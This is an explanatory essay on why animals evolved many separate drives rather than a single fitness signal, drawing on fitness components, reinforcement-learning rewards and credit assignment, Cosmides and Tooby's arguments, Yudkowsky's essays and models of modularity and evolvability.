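# Why brains evolved many separate drives instead of one signal for fitness

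## Fitness, drives and rewards: the question and its terms

Natural selection favours a heritable trait only because animals that carry it leave more copies of their genes to later generations than animals that lack it. Biologists call an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations its fitness. Yet animals do not seem to follow any single signal for fitness. Hunger makes an animal look for food, and thirst makes it look for water. Fear, lust, pain and attachment to its young also motivate it, and these drives often conflict. Evolutionary psychologists, biologists, economists and AI researchers have offered explanations for this since the late 1970s, mostly for different purposes and in different terms.

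The existence of many drives is a puzzle because a single signal is a plausible design. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, normally gives the program one number to maximise, and some programs trained this way play board games better than any person. Animals might likewise have evolved to pursue reproductive success itself. In *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) argue that getting food, finding a mate and raising young are different problems, and that our ancestors' minds could solve them only because selection had built in specific content for each, including concepts such as predator, kin and "my child". But their claim is about the mind's mechanisms in general, and a mechanism for recognising one's own child need not come with its own reward. Even if they are right, the brain could still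 have one reward or many.

### Fitness and its components

*A theory of consciousness*, a theoretical paper on the brain, treats fitness as an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce. Fitness is thus an expected value, and the actual number of offspring varies randomly around it. Identical twins have the same fitness even if lightning happens to kill one of them. Nothing in nature calculates this value, which summarises which genes tend to become more common.

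Biologists break fitness into factors, called fitness components, such as survival, mating success, fertility and the survival of offspring. *Partitioning the Fitness Components of RNA Populations Evolving In Vitro* gives the usual reason, which is that the breakdown shows which pressures matter most. How the components combine matters for the rest of this report, so a small example follows.

Take an animal that breeds in a single season. Let *s* be the chance that it lives until then, *m* the number of matings it can expect if it does (each producing one offspring), and *o* the chance that an offspring survives to breed in turn. The expected number of breeding offspring is

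W = s × m × o

With s = 0.5, m = 4 and o = 0.5, W is 1. A mutation that makes the animal bolder in courtship might raise m to 6 and cut s to 0.4. W then rises to 1.2, and selection favours the mutation even though more of its carriers die young. Another mutation might make the animal so cautious that s rises to 0.95 but it never leaves cover to court. Then m is 0, so W is 0 however high s is.

The worth of an improvement therefore depends on the other factors. Adding 0.05 to survival gives the original animal another 0.1 offspring and gives the cautious one nothing. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log W = log s + log m + log o, so doubling the number of matings is worth exactly as much as doubling the survival of offspring, provided that no factor is zero. (The example leaves out help to relatives, who carry copies of the same genes. A sterile worker bee can contribute genes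 to later generations by that route.)

The same arithmetic applies to real animals. McDonald, Edmunds and colleagues (2025), in *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection*, kept fruit flies in groups of eight and recorded their matings for four hours a day over three days. They wrote a male's reproductive success as T = M × N × P, where M is the number of his mates, N is their average fecundity and P is the share of their eggs that he fertilised. A male with many mates still has no offspring if his rivals' sperm fertilise every egg. To measure P, the researchers had to use mutant strains, so that the studied male's daughters had red eyes and his rivals' daughters had white eyes.

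The number of offspring an animal produces over its lifetime varies widely in the wild. *Sex-specific effects of early-life adversity on adult fitness in a wild mammal* (Drake, Ravindran and colleagues, 2025) used nearly four decades of records of Soay sheep on the Scottish islands of St Kilda. Among sheep that survived their first year, females had from 0 to 20 lambs over a lifetime and males from 0 to 94, and most males fathered few or none. The study also shows why measuring only one component of fitness can mislead. Harsh weather in the first winter lowered lambs' chances of survival, especially for males, but the males that survived it had higher fitness as adults. This is probably because the weather killed the weaker lambs, so the result does not mean that a hard winter benefits a lamb.

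Biologists can rarely observe fitness itself, so they measure stand-ins called fitness proxies. The review *Contextual modulation of social and endocrine correlates of fitness* describes wide agreement on the concept of fitness but many working definitions, such as the number of offspring an animal produces during an experiment. In discussions of motivation, "fitness proxy" instead means a quantity that the animal can sense and that tended to go with fitness in its ancestors' environment. Sweetness and body temperature are examples. Such a proxy can keep motivating the animal after the environment has changed and the link to fitness has weakened.

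### Rewards, values and credit

Reinforcement learning provides terms for what happens inside the animal. An agent, which may be a program or an animal, acts in some situation, arrives in a new one and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that turns situations into rewards. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, match these rewards to the primary rewards of animals, which evolution fixed in advance because they were relevant to reproductive success. They also place the source of reward inside the animal. Food is outside the animal, but the animal's body and brain produce the reward signal when it eats, and the signal depends on whether the animal is hungry. The reward function can evolve because it is part of the organism.

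A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition. The return from time *t* is the sum of all later rewards, each weighted by how soon it comes:

Z(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it, given how the agent currently behaves.

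Suppose a drink gives a thirsty animal a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and there are no other rewards on the way. The riverbank, where the animal's next action is to drink, has a value of 1. The path one step before it has a value of 0.9, and the ridge before that has a value of 0.81. The animal doesn't need to know these values at the start. Each time it moves, it adjusts its estimate for the place it just left towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the place it reached. Over repeated trips, value spreads backwards from the water, and the ridge becomes attractive even though the animal never receives a reward there. Psychologists call this acquired attraction secondary reward.

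Telling a primary reward from a secondary one takes evidence. Clark Hull's drive theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the mid-twentieth century, traced all behaviour either to primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or to motives learned through association with those drives. Exploration did not fit this theory because, as Singh and colleagues recount, hungry rats would sometimes explore a new space rather than eat, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach one. A secondary reward also loses its force unless the primary reward keeps following it, but animals stayed motivated to explore without any such pairing. Most psychologists concluded that the motive was innate. A drive is therefore best defined more broadly than in Hull's theory, as an innate signal that makes one class of events good or bad for the animal, often depending on the state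 of its body. This definition includes curiosity, which corrects no bodily deficit.

All this learning faces the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to a 1961 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and explain that it is hard because feedback comes late, is noisy, and carries little information about its causes. An animal that falls ill may have eaten forty things in the previous two days. Very rare rewards make the problem harder. *SpikeCredit* (2026), which proposes a learning method based on artificial spiking neurons, still describes them as a fundamental challenge, because many step-by-step explanations fit the same final outcome. Discounting adds to the difficulty. With γ at 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away contributes about 0.00004 of its size to the value of the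 present situation. Setting γ to 1 removes this shrinkage, but the agent must still work out which of the thousand or so actions led to the reward.

Credit assignment is also a problem across generations, for genes instead of actions. An animal's reproductive success depends on its whole genome and on luck, so a useful mutation can disappear because it sat beside a harmful one or because its carrier was unlucky. Pleiotropy, the influence of one gene on several traits, adds to the problem because a change that improves one trait may damage another. Modularity, organisation into parts that can each change with little effect on the others, limits this damage. It may be one source of evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use.

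Singh and colleagues join the two time scales into a pair of nested searches. Within a life, the agent searches for a good value function, given its rewards. Across lives, evolution searches for a good reward function. They define the optimal reward function as the one under which a given agent achieves the highest expected fitness:

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

In this formula, *h* is the complete history of a life lived with reward function *r*, F(h) is the resulting fitness, and E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into and the lives it might lead there. Both *r* and F return a single number, but the definition does not require them to be the same function. The best reward function for an agent depends on what it can sense, remember and learn in the time it has. A bounded agent, one with limited knowledge, memory, computation or time to learn,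 may achieve higher fitness by pursuing something other than fitness.

### Three meanings of "one fitness proxy"

The alternative to many drives is often described loosely, as "one signal for fitness". That phrase can refer to three quite different designs.

**A reward only for offspring.** Singh and colleagues use the name "fitness-based reward" for a reward function that translates fitness directly, for example by giving 1 for the birth of a child and 0 at all other times. This reward tracks the number of births accurately, but it is almost always 0. A ram that never fathers a lamb would never receive a reward, so no value could spread backwards to grazing or finding shelter. (This is a problem only for behaviour that has to be learned, since an animal born with all the right behaviour would not need a reward.) Animals may also be unable to sense the event being rewarded. McDonald and colleagues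 needed eye-colour mutations to find out which male had fathered which fly, and Drake and colleagues relied mainly on a genetic pedigree. A male fly or sheep has no such test. A reward at birth also does not directly favour keeping the young alive afterwards, which is the factor *o* in the example above.

A brain might instead track one quantity that usually goes with fitness, such as stored energy. Energy would provide a regular signal, since it rises and falls all day and the body can measure it. But it is a poor guide to mating, because an animal that spent the breeding season eating instead of mating would score well on this measure and leave no descendants. *A theory of consciousness* discusses an internal estimate of fitness itself, using "fitness" in a sense that changes from moment to moment with the supply of food and the animal's health. To compute this single estimate, a brain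 would still need separate inputs about food, injury, mates and young, along with some built-in rule for how much each matters.

An animal might have an explicit concept of fitness, meaning that it understands what reproductive success is and can reason about how to achieve it. It would not need a reward at each birth, because it could plan towards an outcome it had never experienced. But it would have to understand heredity, which even humans understood poorly until the last two centuries, and predict which of today's choices would lead to more descendants decades from now.

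An argument against one of these designs may not apply to the other two. Births are rare, which is a problem for a reward given only for offspring but not for a signal based on energy. Well-fed animals can fail to breed, so energy is a flawed signal, but this is not a problem for a reward for births. Neither point rules out a sufficiently well-informed reasoner pursuing fitness directly. Objections based on the limits of animal reasoning don't apply to a simple innate reward, which requires no reasoning.

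### How many signals, and how many scales

The contrast between "many drives" and "one signal" is ambiguous in another way, because it can refer either to how many things a brain registers as good or bad or to how many scales it uses to compare them.

Engineers have built artificial motivational systems that combine several innate signals on one scale. As Singh and colleagues describe them, these systems often monitor several important variables, such as fuel and temperature, and turn any reduction in need into a single reward for a learning algorithm. Suppose a robot scores its total need as its fuel deficit plus twice its temperature error, and its reward is the amount by which that total falls. Going to the charger would cut the fuel deficit by 5 but raise the temperature error by 1, for a reward of 5 − 2 = 3. Going into the shade would cut the temperature error by 2 and leave the fuel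 unchanged, for a reward of 4, so the robot goes into the shade. The scale is a common currency in which one unit of temperature error counts as much as two units of fuel deficit.

A second robot has the same two sensors and follows a rule. If the temperature is above the limit, it cools down, and otherwise it recharges. It never compares the two needs in a common unit. Like the first robot, it goes into the shade when it is too hot, so an observer who sees only one choice cannot tell which robot made it.

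The same holds for brains. Anatomists who find separate innate circuits for hunger and thirst have learned something about the number of signals, but those circuits might feed one common currency, several separate learning systems, or a fixed order of priority. The fact that selection has a single criterion doesn't settle the matter either, because an animal whose brain has no common currency could still leave more descendants than its rivals. To tell the two robots apart, an experimenter has to vary the options they are offered. If the charger cuts the fuel deficit by more than 6, the first robot leaves the shade for it, while the second stays in the shade until it has cooled down, however much the charger would cut the deficit.

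## 1979 to 2007: the case against a general drive to maximise fitness

By the 1970s biologists could explain much animal behaviour by its effects on the spread of genes, and many expected to explain human behaviour the same way. The field became known as sociobiology, after a 1975 book by the biologist Edward O. Wilson. According to an essay in the magazine Discover, the slogan that summed it up was that people strive to spread their genes. Taken literally, the slogan means that people have one overriding motive, and that hunger, lust and love of children only serve it.

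Much of what people do contradicts the idea of a general drive to maximise fitness. They use contraception, take vows of celibacy, adopt unrelated children and go without food to buy heroin. One response is to look for hidden genetic benefits. Celibate people, for instance, might help raise so many nieces and nephews that they spread more copies of their genes than they would as parents. The essay in Discover calls such explanations strained. It gives only a few, odd examples of people who do seem to pursue fitness, such as a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen.

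The anthropologist Donald Symons objected to the idea of a general drive to maximise fitness, as well as to its poor fit with behaviour. In *The Evolution of Human Sexuality* (1979), he separated the question of why sexual desires evolved from the question of what people desire. He made the general argument in *On the Use and Misuse of Darwinism in the Study of Human Behavior* (1992). No single organ pumps blood, digests food and nourishes an embryo, because the three tasks have too little in common. Finding food, choosing a mate and selecting a place to live differ just as much, so Symons concluded that no general-purpose mechanism could do them all. An instruction to maximise fitness would not help, because it specifies a result but not how to reach it.

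The comparison with organs is only suggestive, because a computer can do accounts and play chess on the same processor, given the right programs. Showing that a brain could not work this way requires comparing the information an animal has with the information it would need.

Cosmides and Tooby (1995) took up that task in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, a chapter that revised one they had published in 1987. They compare "maximise your fitness" with the commandment to love one's neighbour as oneself. The commandment does not settle who should pay when a neighbour's ox falls into your pit, which is why the Talmud had to work out rulings for particular cases. They give three arguments that a mind cannot run on such a general rule. The arguments target both the idea that animals have fitness as their only goal and the idea that they have only one method of learning, with no built-in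 content, and an argument can refute one of these ideas without refuting the other.

### What counts as an error

To learn from success and failure, an animal must be able to tell them apart. Cosmides and Tooby argue that no single standard separates the two for every problem. *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2005) illustrates this with someone who chooses foods for their kindness and friends for their flavour.

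The same fact can call for opposite responses in different situations. Suppose a woman knows that a man is her brother. Having sex with him would be an error, because inbreeding harms offspring. Refusing to help him when he is in trouble would often be an error too, and so would going near him when she has an infectious disease. If she learned from the first case to avoid her brother and applied that lesson everywhere, she would lose an ally.

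Helping relatives also has an arithmetic of its own. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when

c < r × b

Here *c* is the reduction in the helper's own reproduction, *b* is the increase in the relative's reproduction, and *r* is the chance that the relative shares a given gene through common descent. For a full brother *r* is 1/2, so selection favours giving up one child only if the brother gains more than two. For a first cousin *r* is 1/8, so the cousin must gain more than eight. An animal that follows this rule needs some way to recognise its relatives and tell close ones from distant ones, and that information doesn't help it decide whether to eat a berry.

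This argument counts against a brain that tracks only stored energy or some other single bodily quantity, but it does not rule out a fitness goal. Sex with a brother and indifference to his troubles are both errors because they tend to lower fitness. Cosmides and Tooby accept that fitness is a general standard of success, but they argue separately that an animal cannot observe it at the moment of choice.

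The argument also does not exclude a single learning method. One learning algorithm could receive separate innate rewards for food, warmth and sex, just as the robot in the previous section combined fuel and temperature into one reward. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that there must be as many specialised subsystems as incompatible kinds of success, but this follows only for the mechanisms that evaluate outcomes, not for those that learn from them.

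The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He held that the job of cognition is to form true beliefs, and that truth is a general standard of success because a belief can be true or false whatever it is about. He also argued that specialised mechanisms need something less specialised to sort situations for them. A mechanism for handling social exchange, for example, can only work on situations that have already been identified as social exchanges.

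Tooby and Cosmides answer that the mind's specialised systems need not depend on a mechanism that first sorts each input and sends it to a single system. A system for dealing with animals might respond to anything that moves by itself, including a robot or a cartoon, and several systems might process information about the same person at once. This reduces the sorting problem, but each system still needs cues that pick out roughly the right cases.

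Their reply on truth is better, because true beliefs do not tell an animal what to do. A human mother cares for her infant, a predator would eat it and a parasite would live in it, yet all three could be right about every fact concerning the infant. They differ in what they value, and those values have to come from somewhere. Fodor's point still holds for belief, since one general system for finding out what is true could serve many different drives.

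### What one lifetime cannot reveal

Cosmides and Tooby's second argument is that a person cannot observe which choices lead to higher fitness. They simplify fitness to the number of grandchildren a person has by the end of life, and ask how someone with no innate preferences would use this standard to choose between eating fruit and eating faeces. A person who eats faeces is more likely to catch parasites, but someone who ate fruit and had five grandchildren cannot know how many they would have had on the other diet. The smell of faeces gives no guidance without an innate dislike of it, since the same smell attracts dung flies.

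Watching other people would help a little. Suppose the worse diet cuts the expected number of grandchildren from 4 to 3.6, and that the number varies between people for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 4. An observer would have to follow about 800 people on each diet for the difference of 0.4 to reach twice its standard error. The observer would also have to wait two generations for the result, which is too late to help them choose what to eat.

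Natural selection can act on the same small difference without anyone noticing it. Genes that make people dislike the worse diet leave slightly more copies on average, so the dislike spreads over many generations. An animal can therefore inherit a response to a danger that neither it nor any of its ancestors ever detected.

Tooby and Cosmides point out that the harm done by inbreeding is hard to recognise, because many inbred conceptions fail before anyone knows of them and a child's defects could have any number of causes. A woman who lost a baby might as easily blame the father's eye colour or the time of day as his kinship to her. But among our ancestors, people who grew up in the same household were usually close relatives. A mechanism that makes people feel sexual disgust towards those they grew up with therefore prevents most inbreeding, even if they don't know what inbreeding does.

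This is the strongest of the three arguments against a fitness goal. It rules out an animal that starts life with no relevant knowledge and is rewarded only for offspring, but not one born with fitness as its goal and the belief that faeces lower fitness. It also doesn't rule out general learning, because an animal with an innate disgust at the smell of faeces could learn by ordinary trial and error where the smell comes from. Economists later built formal models of what an animal cannot know and derived from them which things it should value.

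Through cultural learning, a group can solve a problem over generations without any member understanding it. If families that soak a poisonous root before cooking it stay healthier, and their neighbours copy healthy families, the practice can spread as a useful gene does. This complicates Cosmides and Tooby's argument that imitation would not make a general fitness drive workable, because copying helps only if the person copied has already solved the problem. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) the psychologist Cecilia Heyes gave culture a much larger role. She argued that distinctively human ways of thinking, including imitation itself and the ability to read other minds, come mainly from culture, and that children build them with general learning mechanisms.

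If Heyes is right, knowledge that one person could not discover in a lifetime need not be in the genes. Her account still includes innate differences in temperament and attention, such as greater tolerance of other people and infants' tendency to look at faces. A child who copies healthy neighbours also has to care about health, or food, or the neighbours' approval. Heyes's theory is therefore a much stronger challenge to the claim that humans have many specialised ways of learning than to the claim that they have several innate drives.

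### Too many possible actions

The third argument is that a mechanism with no built-in content would have too many options to consider. A person facing a charging tiger could run, smile, sing or turn a cartwheel, and such a mechanism would have to consider them all. If an animal can make any of ten movements each second, the number of possible sequences grows tenfold each second and reaches ten billion after ten seconds. Computer scientists call this growth combinatorial explosion. Cosmides and Tooby propose that a specialised mechanism limits the options to flight, fight or concealment as soon as it detects a predator.

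The same difficulty affects credit assignment. As Tooby and Cosmides remark, a person's entire life precedes a bout of nausea, and a learner with no built-in biases would have to treat all of it as a possible cause. Animals, however, learn some links more readily than others. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour afterwards, but rats that received electric shocks avoided the lights and the noise. Rats can learn to link a taste with nausea in a single trial, even when the nausea comes hours later. An innate tendency to connect illness with taste thus rules out most of the possible causes in advance.

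Combinatorial explosion rules out a learning method with no built-in content, but it leaves open how many drives an animal has. Having fifty drives would not help an animal in front of the tiger if it had no built-in expectations. If it were born with a short list of responses to predators, it would cope even if fitness were its only goal.

Cosmides and Tooby also drew on AI and linguistics. At the time, programmers had to give a program a great deal of knowledge about a problem before it could solve it, and many linguists thought that no general-purpose learner could acquire the grammar of a language from what a child hears. Both points are weaker now that large language models have learned to write grammatical English by a general method of learning from text. A general learner can therefore acquire grammar, but these models need far more text than any child hears, so innate knowledge may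 still explain how children learn so quickly.

The philosopher Richard Samuels found a gap in the argument that does not depend on AI. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (1998), he pointed out that knowledge can be innate without a separate mechanism for each problem. One general reasoning system could draw on an inherited store of information about predators, kin and food. Garcia and Koelling's result fits either design. Rats may have a special mechanism for learning about poisons, or a general one that starts with a strong expectation that tastes cause illness.

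The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald defended general mechanisms more directly in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (2005). They argued that ancestral environments kept producing new problems, and that no specialised mechanism could have evolved for a problem that had never occurred before. General intelligence and conditioning are fallible, but they let an animal obtain food or status in ways that none of its ancestors used. This criticism presupposes that the animal already has evolved goals, including food and status.

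Cosmides and Tooby had allowed for such mechanisms. They wrote that imitation and conditioning, if guided by specialised mechanisms, can supplement those mechanisms and widen the range of problems that people can solve. In their 2005 chapter they added that theory and logic alone cannot settle how specialised a given mechanism is. In one set of experiments they cited, people noticed changes to animals in a scene faster and more reliably than changes to vehicles, although cars are more dangerous to modern city-dwellers. This is evidence for specialised attention, but it does not show that people have a separate reward related to animals or a special method of learning about them.

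Both sides accept that there are several innate drives, but they disagree about how many. Cosmides and Tooby call motivation the part of the mind that is hardest to make general, because sex, eating, drinking and keeping warm have no common element to reward. Even Hull's drive theory started from several innate drives. Tooby and Cosmides think there are scores of separate motives, including some for friendship, snakes and being watched, but their arguments do not give a number. Other researchers later tried to test such lists.

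The arguments also leave open how motives combine. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that a bumblebee might forage while the risk from predators is low and switch to escape when one appears. They add that every animal needs some overall system for choosing between activities, and allow that this system might compare outcomes in a common currency.

### Adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers

Cosmides and Tooby call organisms "adaptation executors, and not fitness pursuers". An adaptation is a mechanism that exists because its effects raised the fitness of the ancestors that had it. It produces its effects whenever the right conditions occur, even if those effects no longer raise fitness.

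The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the phrase popular in 2007 with an essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the website Read the Sequences. His main example is the taste for sugar and fat. Both were scarce fifty thousand years ago, and people who liked them got more of the calories they needed. People still like them, even though ice cream now contains more sugar and fat than any food available then. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver. Its designer chose a shape to suit a purpose, but the tool contains only the shape, so it does not change when someone meets a flat-head screw.

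The two descriptions predict different responses when someone learns that a habit lowers fitness. A person who cared only about fitness would lose interest in ice cream once they learned it was harmful, while a person with an evolved taste for sugar would still like it but might, with effort, eat less. Contraception provides a similar test. Small families by themselves are weak evidence against a general drive to maximise fitness, because parents with fewer children can give each of them more. People who knowingly choose to have no children, and don't spend the time helping relatives instead, are clearer evidence.

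People can easily mistake the function of a behaviour for the animal's goal. Birds that mate outside the pair want to mate, without knowing that mating produces chicks. Yet the essay in Discover quotes a linguist who wrote that these birds usually aim to make babies, while human adulterers usually try to avoid them. The human adulterers also want sex, but unlike the birds, they know it can lead to babies and how to prevent that.

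Some critics think the contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness is false. A chess program executes instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it tries to win. If it misjudges a position and loses, it is still a maximiser, though a fallible one. In the same way, the critics say, animals maximise expected fitness by executing adaptations, and they fail when the world no longer matches the expectations built into them.

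The idea that animals maximise fitness is a fair description of what selection tends to produce in the environment where it acted, but it predicts behaviour badly in other environments. Many chess programs score each position and choose the move that leads to the best one, so the goal plays a part in every choice. Nothing in an animal has to correspond to fitness in that way. A couple who decide against having children know how this affects their number of descendants, but they want something else.

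### Possible in principle, but drives came first

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides went further and wrote that a goal such as maximising fitness is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Their arguments do not support so strong a claim. A chess program has winning as its goal even though it cannot work out every game to the end and has to estimate. Biologists estimate fitness too, as Drake and colleagues did for Soay sheep. An animal could not learn to make such estimates from its own experience, but a system that inherited the knowledge or had access to science might.

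Yudkowsky grants this in *Thou Art Godshatter*, also on Read the Sequences. He describes an imaginary creature that cares only about fitness and is born knowing what usually increases it. The creature would not need hunger, because it would know that starving animals do not reproduce. It would not need innate curiosity either, provided it knew that exploring without a specific reason had helped its ancestors reproduce. It would stop eating fatty food if it learned that such food had become harmful. On this view, the argument that animals must have a drive to eat because they would otherwise starve is wrong.

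He argues that no such creature evolved because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An early animal could taste that fruit was sweet and learn how to get more of it, but it could not have worked out that eating fruit in autumn would build up fat, which would keep it alive through winter so that it could mate in spring. Selection therefore favoured rewards for events that came soon after a behaviour and tended to lead to offspring much later.

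Our ancestors already had these rewards when they began to reason about distant consequences, and they used reasoning to plan how to get food, sex and allies. Selection could not then redesign the system, as a human engineer might have, with fitness as the only goal and everything else as knowledge about how to achieve it. Selection keeps small changes that help the animals that carry them, and an animal with half of its drives removed and half of a concept of fitness would probably do worse than its rivals. The concept of fitness is also very new. Darwin published the theory of natural selection in 1859, and the modern notion of inclusive fitness, which counts effects on relatives, dates from the 1960s.

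The order of events in this account is hardly in doubt, since fish learn from rewards and have no concept of reproduction. The claim that evolution could not have redesigned the system is less certain. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how many genetic changes a redesign would have taken, and he accepts that a billion more years of selection might produce creatures that do pursue fitness. His account is also better at explaining why old drives remained than why there were several at the start. To explain why there were several, it relies on the same fact as Cosmides and Tooby's second argument, that an act's effects on reproduction come too late for an animal to learn from them.

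The history also does not explain why selection did not add another drive, a strong wish for many descendants. People understood that sex leads to children long before they understood genes, so they could have acted on such a wish. One possible reason is that the wish would have made little difference. Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex and loved the resulting children would usually have left descendants even without wishing for them.

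## 1996 to 2013: modularity, evolvability and how selection assigns credit

Cosmides and Tooby's argument depends on natural selection responding to differences too small for any individual to notice. Selection can do this, but the number of offspring an animal leaves is a poor measure of any one gene's effect, because it depends on luck and on all the animal's genes together (about 20,000 in a mouse). A gene that improves the appetite for salt may disappear because its carrier drowns in a flood. Since at least the 1970s, biologists have asked whether selection can improve some kinds of organism more easily than others. If organisms with separate parts are easier to improve, that might help explain why animals have separate drives.

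### How a gene gets credit for its effects

In an organism that reproduces by copying its whole genome, a useful mutation stays with whatever other genes its first carrier had. If one of those genes is harmful enough, the lineage dies out and the useful mutation is lost. Sexual reproduction breaks up such combinations. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, and recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, can separate even genes on the same chromosome. Two genes on different chromosomes have a one in two chance of staying together each time a parent passes one of them on, so the chance that they stay together for ten generations is about one in a thousand. Genes close together on a chromosome separate much more slowly. If recombination separates them 1% of the time, the chance is about 90%.

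Copies of a useful gene therefore end up in many different bodies, alongside many different genes, much as patients are randomly allocated in a medical trial. Other genes and luck also affect each carrier, but over many carriers those effects tend to cancel out, leaving the gene's own average effect. Suppose animals leave two offspring on average, with a standard deviation of two, and a gene raises the average by 1%. A biologist would need about 80,000 carriers and as many non-carriers for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A gene with a thousand carriers in each generation reaches that total in 80 generations.

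A new mutation, however, starts with a single carrier. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that the probability of a slightly useful mutation becoming established is about twice its fitness advantage. A mutation that raises fitness by 1% therefore disappears by chance about 98 times out of 100.

Biologists can learn more by recording what happens during an organism's life than by only counting its offspring at the end. In *On the Measurement of Natural and Sexual Selection*, Stevan Arnold and Michael Wade (1984) divided a life into successive episodes, such as survival to adulthood and mating, and measured how far selection in each episode shifts the average of a trait. The shifts add up to the total effect of selection on that average.

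The mutation for bold courtship described earlier cut survival from 0.5 to 0.4 and raised the number of matings per survivor from 4 to 6. If a generation starts with 500 bold newborns and 500 shy ones, 200 bold and 250 shy animals survive to the breeding season, so the share of bold animals falls from 50% to 44.4%. The bold survivors mate 1,200 times and the shy ones 1,000 times. If offspring take after their parents, 54.5% of the next generation is bold. Selection on survival lowers the share by 5.6 points, and selection on mating raises it by 10.1. A biologist who counted only offspring would record the net gain of 4.5 points but would not learn that boldness lowers survival.

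Separating the episodes helps the biologist, but the same gene still raises mating success and lowers survival, so the two effects spread together. A mutation that made the animal bolder towards mates without changing its fear of predators would do better. Survival would stay at 0.5, and expected breeding offspring would rise from 1 to 1.5 instead of 1.2. Whether such a mutation can occur depends on how genes affect behaviour.

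### Evolvability and modularity

In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996), Wagner and Altenberg asked this question about organisms in general. Part of their evidence came from computer science. In 1959 Richard Friedberg reported that he had tried to evolve working computer programs by randomly changing their code. He failed because the changes effectively randomised what the programs did. In 1992 John Koza succeeded by representing programs as branching trees and swapping whole branches between them. A branch often does a job of its own, so it may still be useful in its new place. Both used random variation and selection, but they represented the programs differently.

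Wagner and Altenberg concluded that selection can improve a complex system only if random changes to it are sometimes improvements. They called a genome's ability to produce such improvements evolvability. Evolvability differs from the variation a population already has, so a population of nearly identical animals may still be able to produce many useful variants.

Their main explanation for evolvability is modularity. They call a genome modular when each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function. One of their examples is the fruit fly gene eyeless. In 1995 Georg Halder and colleagues activated it in tissues that don't normally form eyes, and flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. These eyes had corneas, pigment and light receptors, and responded electrically to light. Changing one gene's activity had produced eyes in new places with their parts still fitting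 together.

Selection can improve one part of a modular organism without undoing earlier improvements elsewhere. Sexual recombination breaks up good combinations of genes as readily as bad ones, and modularity may also protect organisms from this harm. If development holds the parts of a functional unit together, recombination shuffles units that already work.

### The cost of changing everything at once

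In 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published a geometric model that shows why widespread side effects are a problem. It represents an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of *n* traits. The best combination of traits is another point, at distance *d* from the organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction and is an improvement if it brings the organism closer to the best point.

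Let θ be the angle between the direction of the mutation and the direction of the best point. By the rule for the sides of a triangle, the mutation helps if cos θ is greater than r/2d. In a space with many dimensions, most random directions are nearly at right angles to the useful one, so cos θ is usually close to 0. Its values follow an approximate bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore

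P ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve's area that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above the mean. In *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity*, arzwa (2021) found in simulations that the bell curve fits very well for about ten or more traits.

With r = 0.2, d = 1 and n = 100, the expression in brackets is 1, and about 16% of mutations help. That share approaches 50% for very small mutations. But mutations with small benefits are easily lost while they are rare, as Haldane's result implies, so mutations of intermediate size speed up adaptation most.

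Orr (2000) combined these two facts in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*. For mutations of a fixed size, the typical gain from a helpful one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does its chance of becoming established, because that chance depends on the gain. The product of the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the share of mutations that help also falls as *n* rises, so Orr concluded that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n. In the example, an organism with 25 traits would adapt about 11 times as fast as one with 100.

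Fisher's model assumes that every mutation affects every trait. Suppose instead that the 100 traits form four modules of 25, and that each mutation affects only one module. If all the misfit lies in one module, *n* is 25 for a mutation there, the expression in brackets falls to 0.5, and the chance of an improvement rises to about 31%. If the misfit is equal in all four modules, each is at distance 0.5 from its own best point, since four times 0.5² is 1. The expression is then 0.2 × 5 / (2 × 0.5) = 1, and the chance of an improvement is 16%, the same as without modules.

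When one module has all the misfit, only a quarter of mutations affect it. The rest can only do harm, because the other modules are already as good as they can be. The overall chance that a mutation helps is therefore about 8%, half of what it was without modules. But helpful mutations bring larger gains and are more likely to become established, so under Orr's assumptions the organism still adapts about 2.8 times as fast.

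*Modularity and the Cost of Complexity* (Welch and Waxman, 2003) examined several such changes to the model and found that they reduce Orr's cost only to a limited extent. Modularity helps when some traits need to change and others do not, because it protects the traits that are already right. This benefit disappears when every trait needs to change. In notes on the study, the blogger senecio7 (2012) adds that a cost proportional to 1/n always remains and that modularity can slow adaptation. The example suggests that some cost remains partly because, with more modules, a smaller share of mutations affects the one that needs to change.

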